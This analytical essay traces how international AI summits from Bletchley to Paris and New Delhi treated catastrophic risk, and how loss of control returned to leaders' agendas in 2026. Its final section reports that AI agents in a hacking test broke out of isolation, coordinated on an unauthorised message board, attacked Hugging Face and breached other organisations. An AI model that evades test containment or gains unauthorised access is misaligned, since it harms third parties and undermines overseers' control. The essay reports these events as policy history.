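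Published counts of the signatories differ slightly, perhaps because some governments signed late. The Law Gazette counts 60 national governments, including China's, plus the EU and the African Union. That was more than twice as many countries as at Bletchley. Dozens of countries attended without signing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in a RUSI commentary that they included several governments from the Bletchley process besides the United States and the United Kingdom, whose refusals made the news.

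### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

The Law Gazette noted that the American government did not give its reasons. The closest it came to an explanation was Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the leaders on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).

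In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance made four main points: American AI would remain the world's best, and other countries should choose the United States as their partner; too much regulation could destroy the industry as it was taking off; AI systems must be free of ideological bias and must not become tools of censorship; and the American government would make sure that AI created jobs for workers. He added that rules restricting AI would unfairly help the companies that already led the market. Vance used this argument against European regulation, while the French commission had said much the same about American companies.

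Vance also warned the audience that accepting cheap technology from authoritarian governments would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. He left before the closing address, in which Macron agreed that Europe should cut red tape but argued that people would need regulation to trust AI. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

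Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but he did not argue that catastrophic risk was small. His claim was about how to win a race, and it could be true even if the race were very dangerous.

Others have guessed at why the United States refused to sign the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the administration disliked its language on diversity and inclusion. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS that they had expected the refusal because Washington resisted strict regulation. A commentator in Worldcrunch took the refusal as a sign that the United States was "going its own way". Dislike of regulation is the weakest of these explanations, because the statement would not have regulated anybody. However, the statement was full of references to inclusion, sustainability and United Nations goals, which the new administration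 was unlikely to want to endorse.

The British government briefly explained why it had not signed the declaration. A spokesperson told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought it did not address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street also denied that it was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". It said that the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). When a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision that July, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same two reasons in almost the same words.

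These reasons are only partly convincing. The leaders did leave out national security, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". If the government believed this, it had grounds for disappointment. But the complaint about "practical clarity" is odd, because Britain had written the Bletchley Declaration, which was no clearer about how anyone would govern AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. A British government source told PYMNTS that Britain had been unable to amend particular wording, but did not identify it.

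British observers offered several explanations for the government's position. UKAI, a trade body, hoped that the government was putting the industry's need for energy ahead of environmental promises. That seems unlikely, since Britain signed a separate sustainability agreement at the same summit. Campos and Touzet thought that Britain might be defending what it had started at Bletchley. Many in the press assumed that ministers wanted to please Trump and avoid tariffs, but Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* focuses on causes in British politics instead. The government may have had several motives. Even if it found the text weak, it might also have found it convenient to side with the United States.

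Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris agreement, and neither publicly gave catastrophic risk as its reason. The text contained no warning of catastrophe, but their refusals were still a loss for anyone who wanted the summits to give one, because these were the two governments best placed to test advanced models. Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that they had the strongest technical expertise in AI security, and most of the leading companies were based in the two countries.

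### What explains the omission

French officials had settled the summit's name and its five tracks, only one of which covered safety, long before 20 January 2025. On that day, three weeks before the summit, Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at what seemed a much lower cost. The organisers' working groups had been meeting since the summer of 2024, months before Trump won the election in November. Trump's return and R1's release are therefore poor explanations for the place of safety in the programme, though both are often cited. They did change the mood in Paris and what people said from the stage.

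American pressure might still have affected the statement, because officials went on drafting it into the new year. According to the *Times* report that RUSI cited, American officials wanted existential risk, the environment and the United Nations all kept out of the text. If so, France gave way only on existential risk, since the leaders wrote at length about the environment in the final statement and referred repeatedly to the work of the United Nations. French negotiators probably never much wanted to include existential risk, as it is hard to believe that they fought successfully for the other two subjects and gave this one up against their will.

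The rivalry between the United States and China better explains the speeches. CSIS described the summit as a display of "major power plays" and took it as a sign that AI had become a matter of competition more than cooperation. Fortune (2025), in an Associated Press report, described a three-way split in which the American government wanted few rules, Europe was tightening them, and China was expanding through state-backed companies. A leader who believes a rival is about to overtake his country has a reason to play down any danger that would justify slowing down. But China did not object to talk of risk. It had endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and PYMNTS reported that its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered in Paris to work with other countries on AI security. Rivalry with China may have made Washington less willing to discuss the danger, but it does not explain why France,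 as host, showed so little interest in the subject.

The organisers clearly wanted to include more countries and more concerns, which explains why work, culture and energy came onto the agenda, but not why the sentence on catastrophic harm had to be removed. The Bletchley Declaration had covered catastrophe alongside the concerns of poorer countries, several of which endorsed it. A similar sentence in Paris would have taken up perhaps 30 of the statement's 799 words. Governments that cared more about access to AI could have signed a statement with that sentence as easily as they had in 2023.

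French industrial interest explains more. In the week before the summit, Neuillé (2025) observed in *From Safety To Action* that Macron hoped to use it to promote French leadership on AI in Europe and beyond. Mistral and the French government had both lobbied for lighter rules under the EU's AI law, and Transformer pointed out that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a cofounder of Mistral. A government that signs a text about catastrophic harm will soon have to explain what it is doing about the companies that build the most capable systems. That would have been awkward for France, which was asking those companies and their investors to build in France that same week.

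French officials may have sincerely believed that the extreme risks were hype and that a few American companies were exploiting the fear of them. In the press kit they warned that a few private companies would come to control AI and that other countries would lose their independence, a concern shared by many people with no stake in Mistral. But a government is less likely to question a belief that suits the national interest, and this one had apparently gone unchallenged since early 2024. Bouverot told her interviewer that she wanted to work from "whatever level of consensus is reached" among scientists. Yet when the expert review that France had supported came out just before the summit, participants had to discuss it in a back room.

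### The warning outside the main hall

People in Paris did talk about catastrophic risk that week, but mostly to others who were already interested in it. The official programme began with a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, where leading researchers, including some Nobel laureates, presented their work. The most practical event for anyone worried about misuse took place on the 11th, while the leaders were meeting elsewhere. It was a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts were due to practise handling attacks that involved AI systems.

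Catastrophic risk received more attention outside the main programme. Companies presented their safety frameworks at the hastily arranged hotel meetings where specialists discussed security threats. On Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened, one group launched Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP), a platform to map the major risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of AI's dangers, supported it, according to The News International. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that Chinese experts also came to Paris and called for cooperation on reducing the risks. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, recorded a discussion that week on whether AI was an existential threat, in which one speaker's short answer was "Yes and no, but mostly no".

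The side events were useful to specialists, and Campos and Touzet thought they showed real progress over the previous year in research on managing AI risks. But the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed more than 100 events for 11 February alone, and a minister would hear about these risks only by knowing of a particular event and wanting to attend. The point of raising a danger at a summit is to reach people who would not seek out a lecture on it. The Paris organisers had more of these people in one building than any earlier host, but spoke to them about other subjects.

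### Failure or correction

The harshest critics thought Paris should have continued the work of Bletchley. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the leaked draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said the speed of progress required "greater focus and urgency". Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, had told reporters beforehand that the summit was "a big fork in the road". CSIS reported that his institute then called on countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague.

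Their argument depends on timing. Amodei expected AI to match human abilities by 2027, or almost certainly by 2030. If he was right, governments had only a few summits left in which to agree on precautions, and they had wasted one in Paris. Amodei had an interest in this forecast, since his company sells the technology and may benefit when people think it powerful. But people could share the complaint without accepting his dates, because uncertainty about the pace of progress is also a reason to prepare early. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* pointed out that the experts whom governments had commissioned thought future progress might be anywhere from slow to extremely rapid, and that methods for managing the risks were still immature.

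The texts support most of this criticism, though some of the critics exaggerated. The leaders mentioned both the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the companies' commitments, and some governments signed agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability. Transformer nevertheless wrote that the Paris summit ignored the promises of Bletchley and Seoul "entirely", and that governments had spent the week doing "nothing". Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk, which is accurate for loss of control, but their plans did include malicious use. The critics were right about risk thresholds. Ministers had set themselves the Paris summit as a deadline, and the leaders let it pass without mentioning it.

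Some scholars and campaigners, however, thought Bletchley had put too much emphasis on AI safety and existential risk. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, were disappointed with the summit but called its declaration a "welcome shift" away from the earlier emphasis on AI safety. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who had attended Bletchley, said before the Paris meeting that Bletchley's focus on existential risk had been "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that talk of existential harm had drawn attention away from other risks and gave policymakers little they could do now.

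Mitchell's second point was serious in 2023, when governments had agreed that there was a danger but had little idea how to measure it. It was much weaker by 2025. In Seoul, ministers had described particular dangerous capabilities, and companies had promised to set limits on them. After that, policymakers who took catastrophic risk seriously could have published proposals for thresholds, asked companies to report on their promises, or paid for more testing.

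The organisers gave only some of the time they took from extreme risks to the harms that people already suffer, which weakens the case for Paris as a correction. Leaders discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time, agreed that its effects on jobs need study, and backed a new platform for AI in the public interest. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of present harms was also "notably muted". A participant concluded in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* that "we missed the opportunity to address the deep global inequalities" to which AI contributes.

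Amba Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the AI industry, came to Paris as delegates. They saw the summit as an attempt to interrupt the industry's promotion of AI and serve the public interest. They thought the supposed race between countries was about to overshadow that aim, while companies and the governments courting them set the terms in private. The shift away from catastrophic risk should have pleased them, but their complaint was similar to Transformer's, that commercial promotion had replaced the discussion each had come for.

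Extreme risks and present harms competed less in Paris than the debate about the summit suggests. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the expert review, said beforehand that he embraced "completely" the French organisers' concern for poorer countries, and that governments should also take precautions against loss of control. The organisers could have addressed both, but the summit's text was weak on extinction risk and inequality alike, and there was a great deal of enthusiasm for investment.

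Critics who agreed that the summit had failed disagreed about the remedy. Campos and Touzet favoured splitting future summits into two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and the other on its public benefits. If that proved impossible, they suggested a separate forum modelled on the early international conferences on nuclear energy. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals. He argued that combining extreme risk with inclusion and growth would set the supporters of each against one another and produce weak results on all three. He wanted a smaller process run with technical and security experts. He thought the Trump administration might accept this more readily because it would affect only the most advanced models.

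## What did the New Delhi summit of February 2026 say about risk, and to whom?

India had co-chaired the Paris summit, and its government wanted the next one to be large and to address what AI could do for poorer countries, rather than return to Bletchley's focus on risk. About 150 people had attended Bletchley. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers from the American think tank Brookings who went to New Delhi, puts attendance there at 300,000. techUK (2026), a British trade body, reported more than 500,000 visitors to the exhibition alone.

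The organisers intended the summit to draw a crowd. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said officials wanted to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. It was also the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country.

### Seven themes and the case for access

Indian officials called the summit's seven working themes "chakras". In the declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments addressed the themes in turn and acknowledged at least one voluntary product under each.

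| Theme | What governments acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on spreading access to AI |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | The "Trusted AI Commons", a collection of technical tools, tests and good practice |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
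| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a guide on energy-efficient AI and infrastructure |

The argument for this agenda starts from who controls the technology. The United States and China together hold roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Most other governments cannot build advanced models and may struggle even to use them, because they lack computers, trained staff or systems that work in local languages. Brookings found that much of the world wants to take part in AI and fears that cost, regulation or unsuitable products will shut it out. In an essay collection for the Carnegie Endowment, Nidhi Singh argued that New Delhi had established development as a legitimate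 basis for international cooperation, which need not wait until governments had settled safety questions.

India also had more immediate interests. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, pointed out that automation threatens jobs in the country's outsourcing industry, and that the government wanted to win business and show off models trained on Indian data. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said after the summit that he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Nolan reported that Indian conglomerates had probably promised a large part of it.

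### One sentence on security

Governments came closest to a warning in the declaration's section on secure and trusted AI, where they wrote, though only in a subordinate clause, that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". In the rest of the sentence, they recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

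The phrase "potential security aspects" is unclear. In computing, security usually means protecting a system from attackers, so a minister could think it refers to hackers stealing a model. Someone already worried about bioweapons or loss of control could read those risks into the phrase, but the drafters gave no example that would lead anyone else to do so.

The words "risk", "harm", "danger" and "safety" appear nowhere in the declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Even in Paris, leaders had said they wanted AI to be "safe". India had named the working theme "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". The declaration also leaves out the earlier summits, the safety promises companies had made in Seoul, and the International AI Safety Report. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis thought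 it particularly striking that governments did not mention the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI or its coming dialogue on AI governance.

News coverage might have made the declaration seem stronger than it was. An Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), said the declaration "struck a cautious tone" on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens. Governments mentioned none of these risks in the declaration. Nolan listed "ethical safeguards and transparency" among its ambitions, but neither is in the text.

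As in Paris, officials had settled the wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated, is dated 10 February, nine days before the leaders' session. It already contained the sentence on security in its final form, so what scientists and company heads said in New Delhi did not change that sentence.

*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a memo by the consultancy DGA Group, reported that the Trusted AI Commons had begun as the "AI Safety Commons" and that negotiators appeared to have softened several of the declaration's provisions under outside pressure. DGA Group did not identify who applied the pressure. If this account is right, India, the developing country that hosted the summit, had wanted the word "safety" in the declaration and another party had wanted it removed.

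### Ninety countries

The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to gather more signatures. On 21 February Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. By 26 February the total had risen to 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The foreign ministry's full list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

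The signatories include twelve African countries, up from three at Bletchley, and ten Latin American countries, up from two. China signed, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Governments this hostile to one another can endorse the same text only if it doesn't require any of them to do anything difficult.

The United States signed the declaration too, although it had refused to sign in Paris. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, still said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", although the declaration contained none. In the published text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he also called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". Unlike in Paris, governments in New Delhi left inclusion and the United Nations out of the declaration, and wrote about the environment only in terms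 of energy and resources. DGA Group noted that "inclusivity" was missing even though it had been a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech.

The United States and India also signed a separate statement on AI on 20 February, the day before India released the declaration, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, the same week. Rejecting the declaration a day after signing the joint statement would have been awkward, and accepting it had no drawbacks for the United States.

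Brookings suggested that the American signature might reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was harsher, telling AFP that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved, not one that meaningfully protects the public". Kak's reading fits the text better, because signing a list of voluntary projects shows very little about what else a government would accept.

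Britain's signature is harder to explain, because its two complaints about the Paris text, on global governance and national security, apply even more to the New Delhi text. But the British government had changed its emphasis. UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), published before the summit, was about growth, jobs and public services. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went further in evidence to MPs and peers on 25 February. Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records him praising Bletchley as a moment of British leadership but also calling it "a very insular, elite conversation" about long-term risk. He welcomed the move towards existing harms, such as threats to children and violence against women. A government with this view had little reason to refuse a text that left out catastrophic risk,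 especially once the United States was signing.

### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which company heads joined Modi on stage to formalise. These cover different matters from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, though the names are similar and *Fortune* described the New Delhi commitments under the heading "A pair of safety commitments".

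In the first commitment, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, which would help governments and researchers study the effects of AI on jobs, skills and productivity. In the second, they agreed to test their models more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially in developing countries. Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen took part alongside the large foreign companies, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

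Neither commitment concerns catastrophic risk. Companies promised nothing about dangerous capabilities or the risk thresholds they had agreed to set in Seoul. Testing in more languages could help indirectly, since a model might refuse to help with a weapon in English but comply in a language its developers had tested less. However, companies could keep the promise without checking for this.

The second promise still has value because language models do not work equally well across the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* (2026) called it "a massive step forward" and credited it to years of work by researchers and campaigners. The promise is also easy for a company to make. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, a sympathetic account of the summit, linked the number of languages spoken in India to the market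 opportunity there.

Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris draft, told Nolan that it was "a good sign" that companies had made any commitments, and hoped that binding international agreements would follow. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, said that participants had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these appeared in the official outcome.

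### Warnings from the stage and outside it

Two company heads spoke about extreme risk on 19 February, the day the leaders attended. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world "urgently" needed safeguards and might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to coordinate them. According to Outlook India, he predicted that early forms of superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work) might be only a couple of years away. But he stressed the danger of concentrated power. "Centralisation of this technology in one company or country could lead to ruin," he said, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*, and he called democratisation the best way to ensure that humanity flourishes.

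Altman's argument suited his host's theme and his company, which wants as many users as it can get. Spreading powerful AI widely makes it harder for one government or company to dominate the others, but it also puts the same capabilities within reach of more people who might misuse them, a difficulty his argument left out.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer to the concerns raised at Bletchley. *Keynote-Dario Amodei*, Digital Watch's record of his speech, shows that he discussed autonomous behaviour by AI models, misuse and economic displacement, as well as the hope of curing diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty. He predicted that AI would soon surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Listeners therefore heard about both routes to catastrophe, but a sceptical minister could easily discount the warning because Amodei's company had just opened an office in Bengaluru and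 counted India as its second-largest market.

Russell gave the bluntest warning in remarks to the news agency AFP. According to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he said that company heads were in an "arms race" that risked wiping out humanity, that they understood the danger, and that governments should pull the brakes. In the version published by Fortune (2026), he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Because he spoke to a news agency, newspaper readers in several countries could learn of his warning, but a head of government in New Delhi might not have heard it.

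Specialists discussed safety among themselves. Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report at an event with Narayan, who told the parliamentary committee that Britain had led the effort to launch it there. The American government did not back the report, according to Chatham House. Groups such as AI Safety Connect and The Future Society took part in sessions on testing. Brookings reported that speakers there repeatedly raised the problem that new models score so highly on existing tests that the tests can no longer measure what the models can do.

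UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "less hype, less fear" and more evidence, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. Kratsios also wanted less fear, but on the 20th he named the UN's dialogue on AI as one of the forums that keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". He also doubted that renaming the summits from "safety" to "action" to "impact" had been more than cosmetic. He argued that a policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He then offered those countries American technology and help paying for it.

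Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought people had abandoned out of fear. The day before, Altman had cited the same industry to argue for international inspectors. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear power, so its history supports Kratsios's argument less than he thought. A serious AI accident might likewise delay the benefits he promised more than warnings would. He did accept that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it, and he supported American laws to protect children and workers.

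### A wider audience for a weaker message

Supporters of the New Delhi approach argue that a warning from a small group of rich countries has limited reach. Komaitis welcomed the emphasis on health, farming and education as "a useful corrective" to discussion that had focused on existential risk or on competition between companies, and thought it would resonate with billions of people for whom AI is a matter of access to services. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that it was good for the world not to see AI only as a race between the United States and China. Another, more practical argument is that a government with engineers and a stake in AI can better judge a warning, and is perhaps more willing to act on it, than one that has only heard about the technology from abroad.

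Safety researchers mostly do not dispute that more countries should take part, but they object to the content of the summit. Russell's argument depends on the danger falling on everyone. If it does, governments new to the series needed a clear warning as much as those that had gone to Bletchley. Instead, they endorsed a sentence about "potential security aspects". Chatham House thought the number of participants was part of the problem, since an event with so many agendas could not make progress on governance. It preferred small expert or regional meetings that would work out solutions and bring them to large summits later, though it warned that the smaller meetings could reproduce the same inequalities of power.

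The weak point in Narayan's defence of the new agenda was his description of Bletchley's subject as "super long-term risk". He had just helped to launch the expert report, and according to Chatham House, scientists had recently warned that real-world evidence of severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was growing. Altman also predicted superintelligence within a couple of years, though he may turn out to be wrong.

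India also probably did not have to give up the warning to get the wider audience. India and several other developing countries had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. DGA Group's account of the renamed "Safety Commons" suggests that the pressure came from outside India. The American administration is an obvious candidate, given Kratsios's speech, but nobody has shown that it asked for the change. If it did, the weaker language secured the very important American signature, but the dozens of new signatories from poorer countries might have signed anyway.

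The larger attendance did not give many more people a say. Komaitis found that civil society and workers' organisations lacked robust representation, and unions had made a similar complaint in 2023. Most of the visitors had come to an exhibition, and Brookings described the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Visitors could learn a great deal about what AI might do for them, but most of the warnings were given elsewhere. Chatham House feared that governments might not have time to build effective international rules before an AI crisis arrived, and advised supporters of such rules to plan how to use such a crisis.

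## What brought catastrophic risk back to leaders' meetings after New Delhi?

In February 2026, governments in New Delhi endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". By the end of November, leaders and ministers had discussed loss of control at the UN Security Council and in Paris, and 32 countries had signed a call to keep frontier AI under human control, all outside the summit series. Events seem to have influenced the leaders more than the summits did. AI agents broke into real computer systems in July, and in September the heads of two leading AI companies said that their industry should pace its development. The summits had a less visible influence, as the officials who wrote the new texts used ideas that governments and companies had first agreed in Seoul.

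| Date in 2026 | Meeting or text | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | G7 summit, Evian | Political leaders and heads of AI companies | Talks that France continued in November |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at the launch | A request that UN members explore a new institution |
| 23 September | UN Security Council, New York | Member states, company heads and Yoshua Bengio | A British promise to put AI at the centre of the G20 in 2027 |
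| 9 November | Meeting at the Élysée Palace, Paris | About 50 leaders, company heads, researchers and others | The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
| 23 November | Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown | About 150 people expected, in person and online | A call to action, without a negotiated text |

### The July break-in and the September warnings

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests.

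These incidents fell far short of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. OpenAI's staff had set the agents a hacking task and moved to contain them once they discovered the attack. But before July, leaders who wanted to act on loss of control had to rely on forecasts and on laboratory experiments with invented scenarios. Anne Bouverot, who organised the 2025 Paris summit, had said there was no evidence of the risk. After July, an official repeating her remark would have had to explain why hundreds of agents had ignored the limits of a test.

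On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies should pace the development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei warned of severe consequences if development did not slow. Both men had spoken of great dangers before, most recently in New Delhi, but now they were also asking for restraint in their own industry. This could cost their companies sales, which made the warning harder to dismiss as advertising. A sceptic could still answer that companies already in the lead have the most to gain from a slowdown that also holds back their rivals. In Paris, JD Vance had said something similar about regulation.

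The G7 meeting at Evian does not fit this explanation, because it took place nearly a month before the break-in. Political leaders met the heads of AI companies there on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The November meeting in Paris continued those talks. Governments talk to company heads for many reasons, often to attract investment, so the Evian meeting alone is weak evidence that anyone there was alarmed.

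### The call from Finland and Norway

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, as leaders were gathering in New York for the UN General Assembly. They wrote that the rapid development of frontier AI models "poses serious risks to safety and security if ...". Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by then, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Both Finland's president and its prime minister signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

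cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* attributes the initiative to reports about the worrying abilities of the newest AI systems. According to Anews, Støre told the Norwegian news outlet VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns that people at AI companies had expressed.

Stubb, Støre and the other leaders described things that had already happened, whereas governments at Bletchley had written about a "potential" for harm and risks that "may arise". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes the leaders as saying that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

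They asked companies for open safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and for enough access for outside evaluators to judge the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd, since only governments can mandate it. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation.

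Their boldest request was for UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would meet if tests showed that a new model's capabilities had passed an agreed level. The proposal is milder than the risk thresholds that companies promised in Seoul, because crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting. Støre compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Altman had done in New Delhi. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is.

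Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call is not binding and that the leaders neither created an agency nor specified the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. By 20 November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

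Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. In a news agency report carried by cash.ch, he said people were losing control of the companies, not of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the American government could already enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. Spielkamp is right about the delay, but his remedy depends on the American administration prosecuting leading American companies that it wants to win the AI race.

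Signing the call also committed a government to very little at home. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether his country was taking a leading role internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation, according to Karadeglija. Prime Minister Mark Carney had been more ambitious. On 20 September, alongside President Emmanuel Macron, he urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. He had also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board.

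UN Secretary-General António Guterres had changed his tone too. In New Delhi in February he had asked for "less hype, less fear". On 16 September he named three "existential threats" and put "runaway artificial intelligence" first, ahead of climate change and inequality. Drafters at Bletchley had avoided the word "existential". Guterres welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative on the day it launched. Events between February and September probably explain his change of tone.

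### Company heads at the Security Council

France presided over the Security Council in September and used the position to call a meeting on AI. On the 23rd the Council's 15 members heard from Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

Amodei said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. Amodei also asked governments to agree that nobody should let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them for misuse and loss of control. Both men also spoke about AI's benefits and warned against letting one company or country hold all of AI's power.

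In New York, Amodei spoke to diplomats whose job is international security, at a meeting devoted solely to that subject. They were better placed to act than his audience in New Delhi, where he had covered much the same dangers at an event that also included speeches about growth and an enormous exhibition.

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, accepted the warning. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said, and promised to make control of AI central to the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. In February Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had welcomed the summits' move away from long-term risk. These statements came from different ministers with different briefs, so they are weaker evidence of a change of mind than Guterres's two speeches.

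The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Less than two years earlier, Bouverot had told a Paris audience that it was time to move on from science fiction. The HAL comparison is memorable but doesn't fit the July incident well, because the agents in that incident were seeking information about a test. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* quotes a more precise warning from Barrot, about abilities in frontier models that nobody had anticipated.

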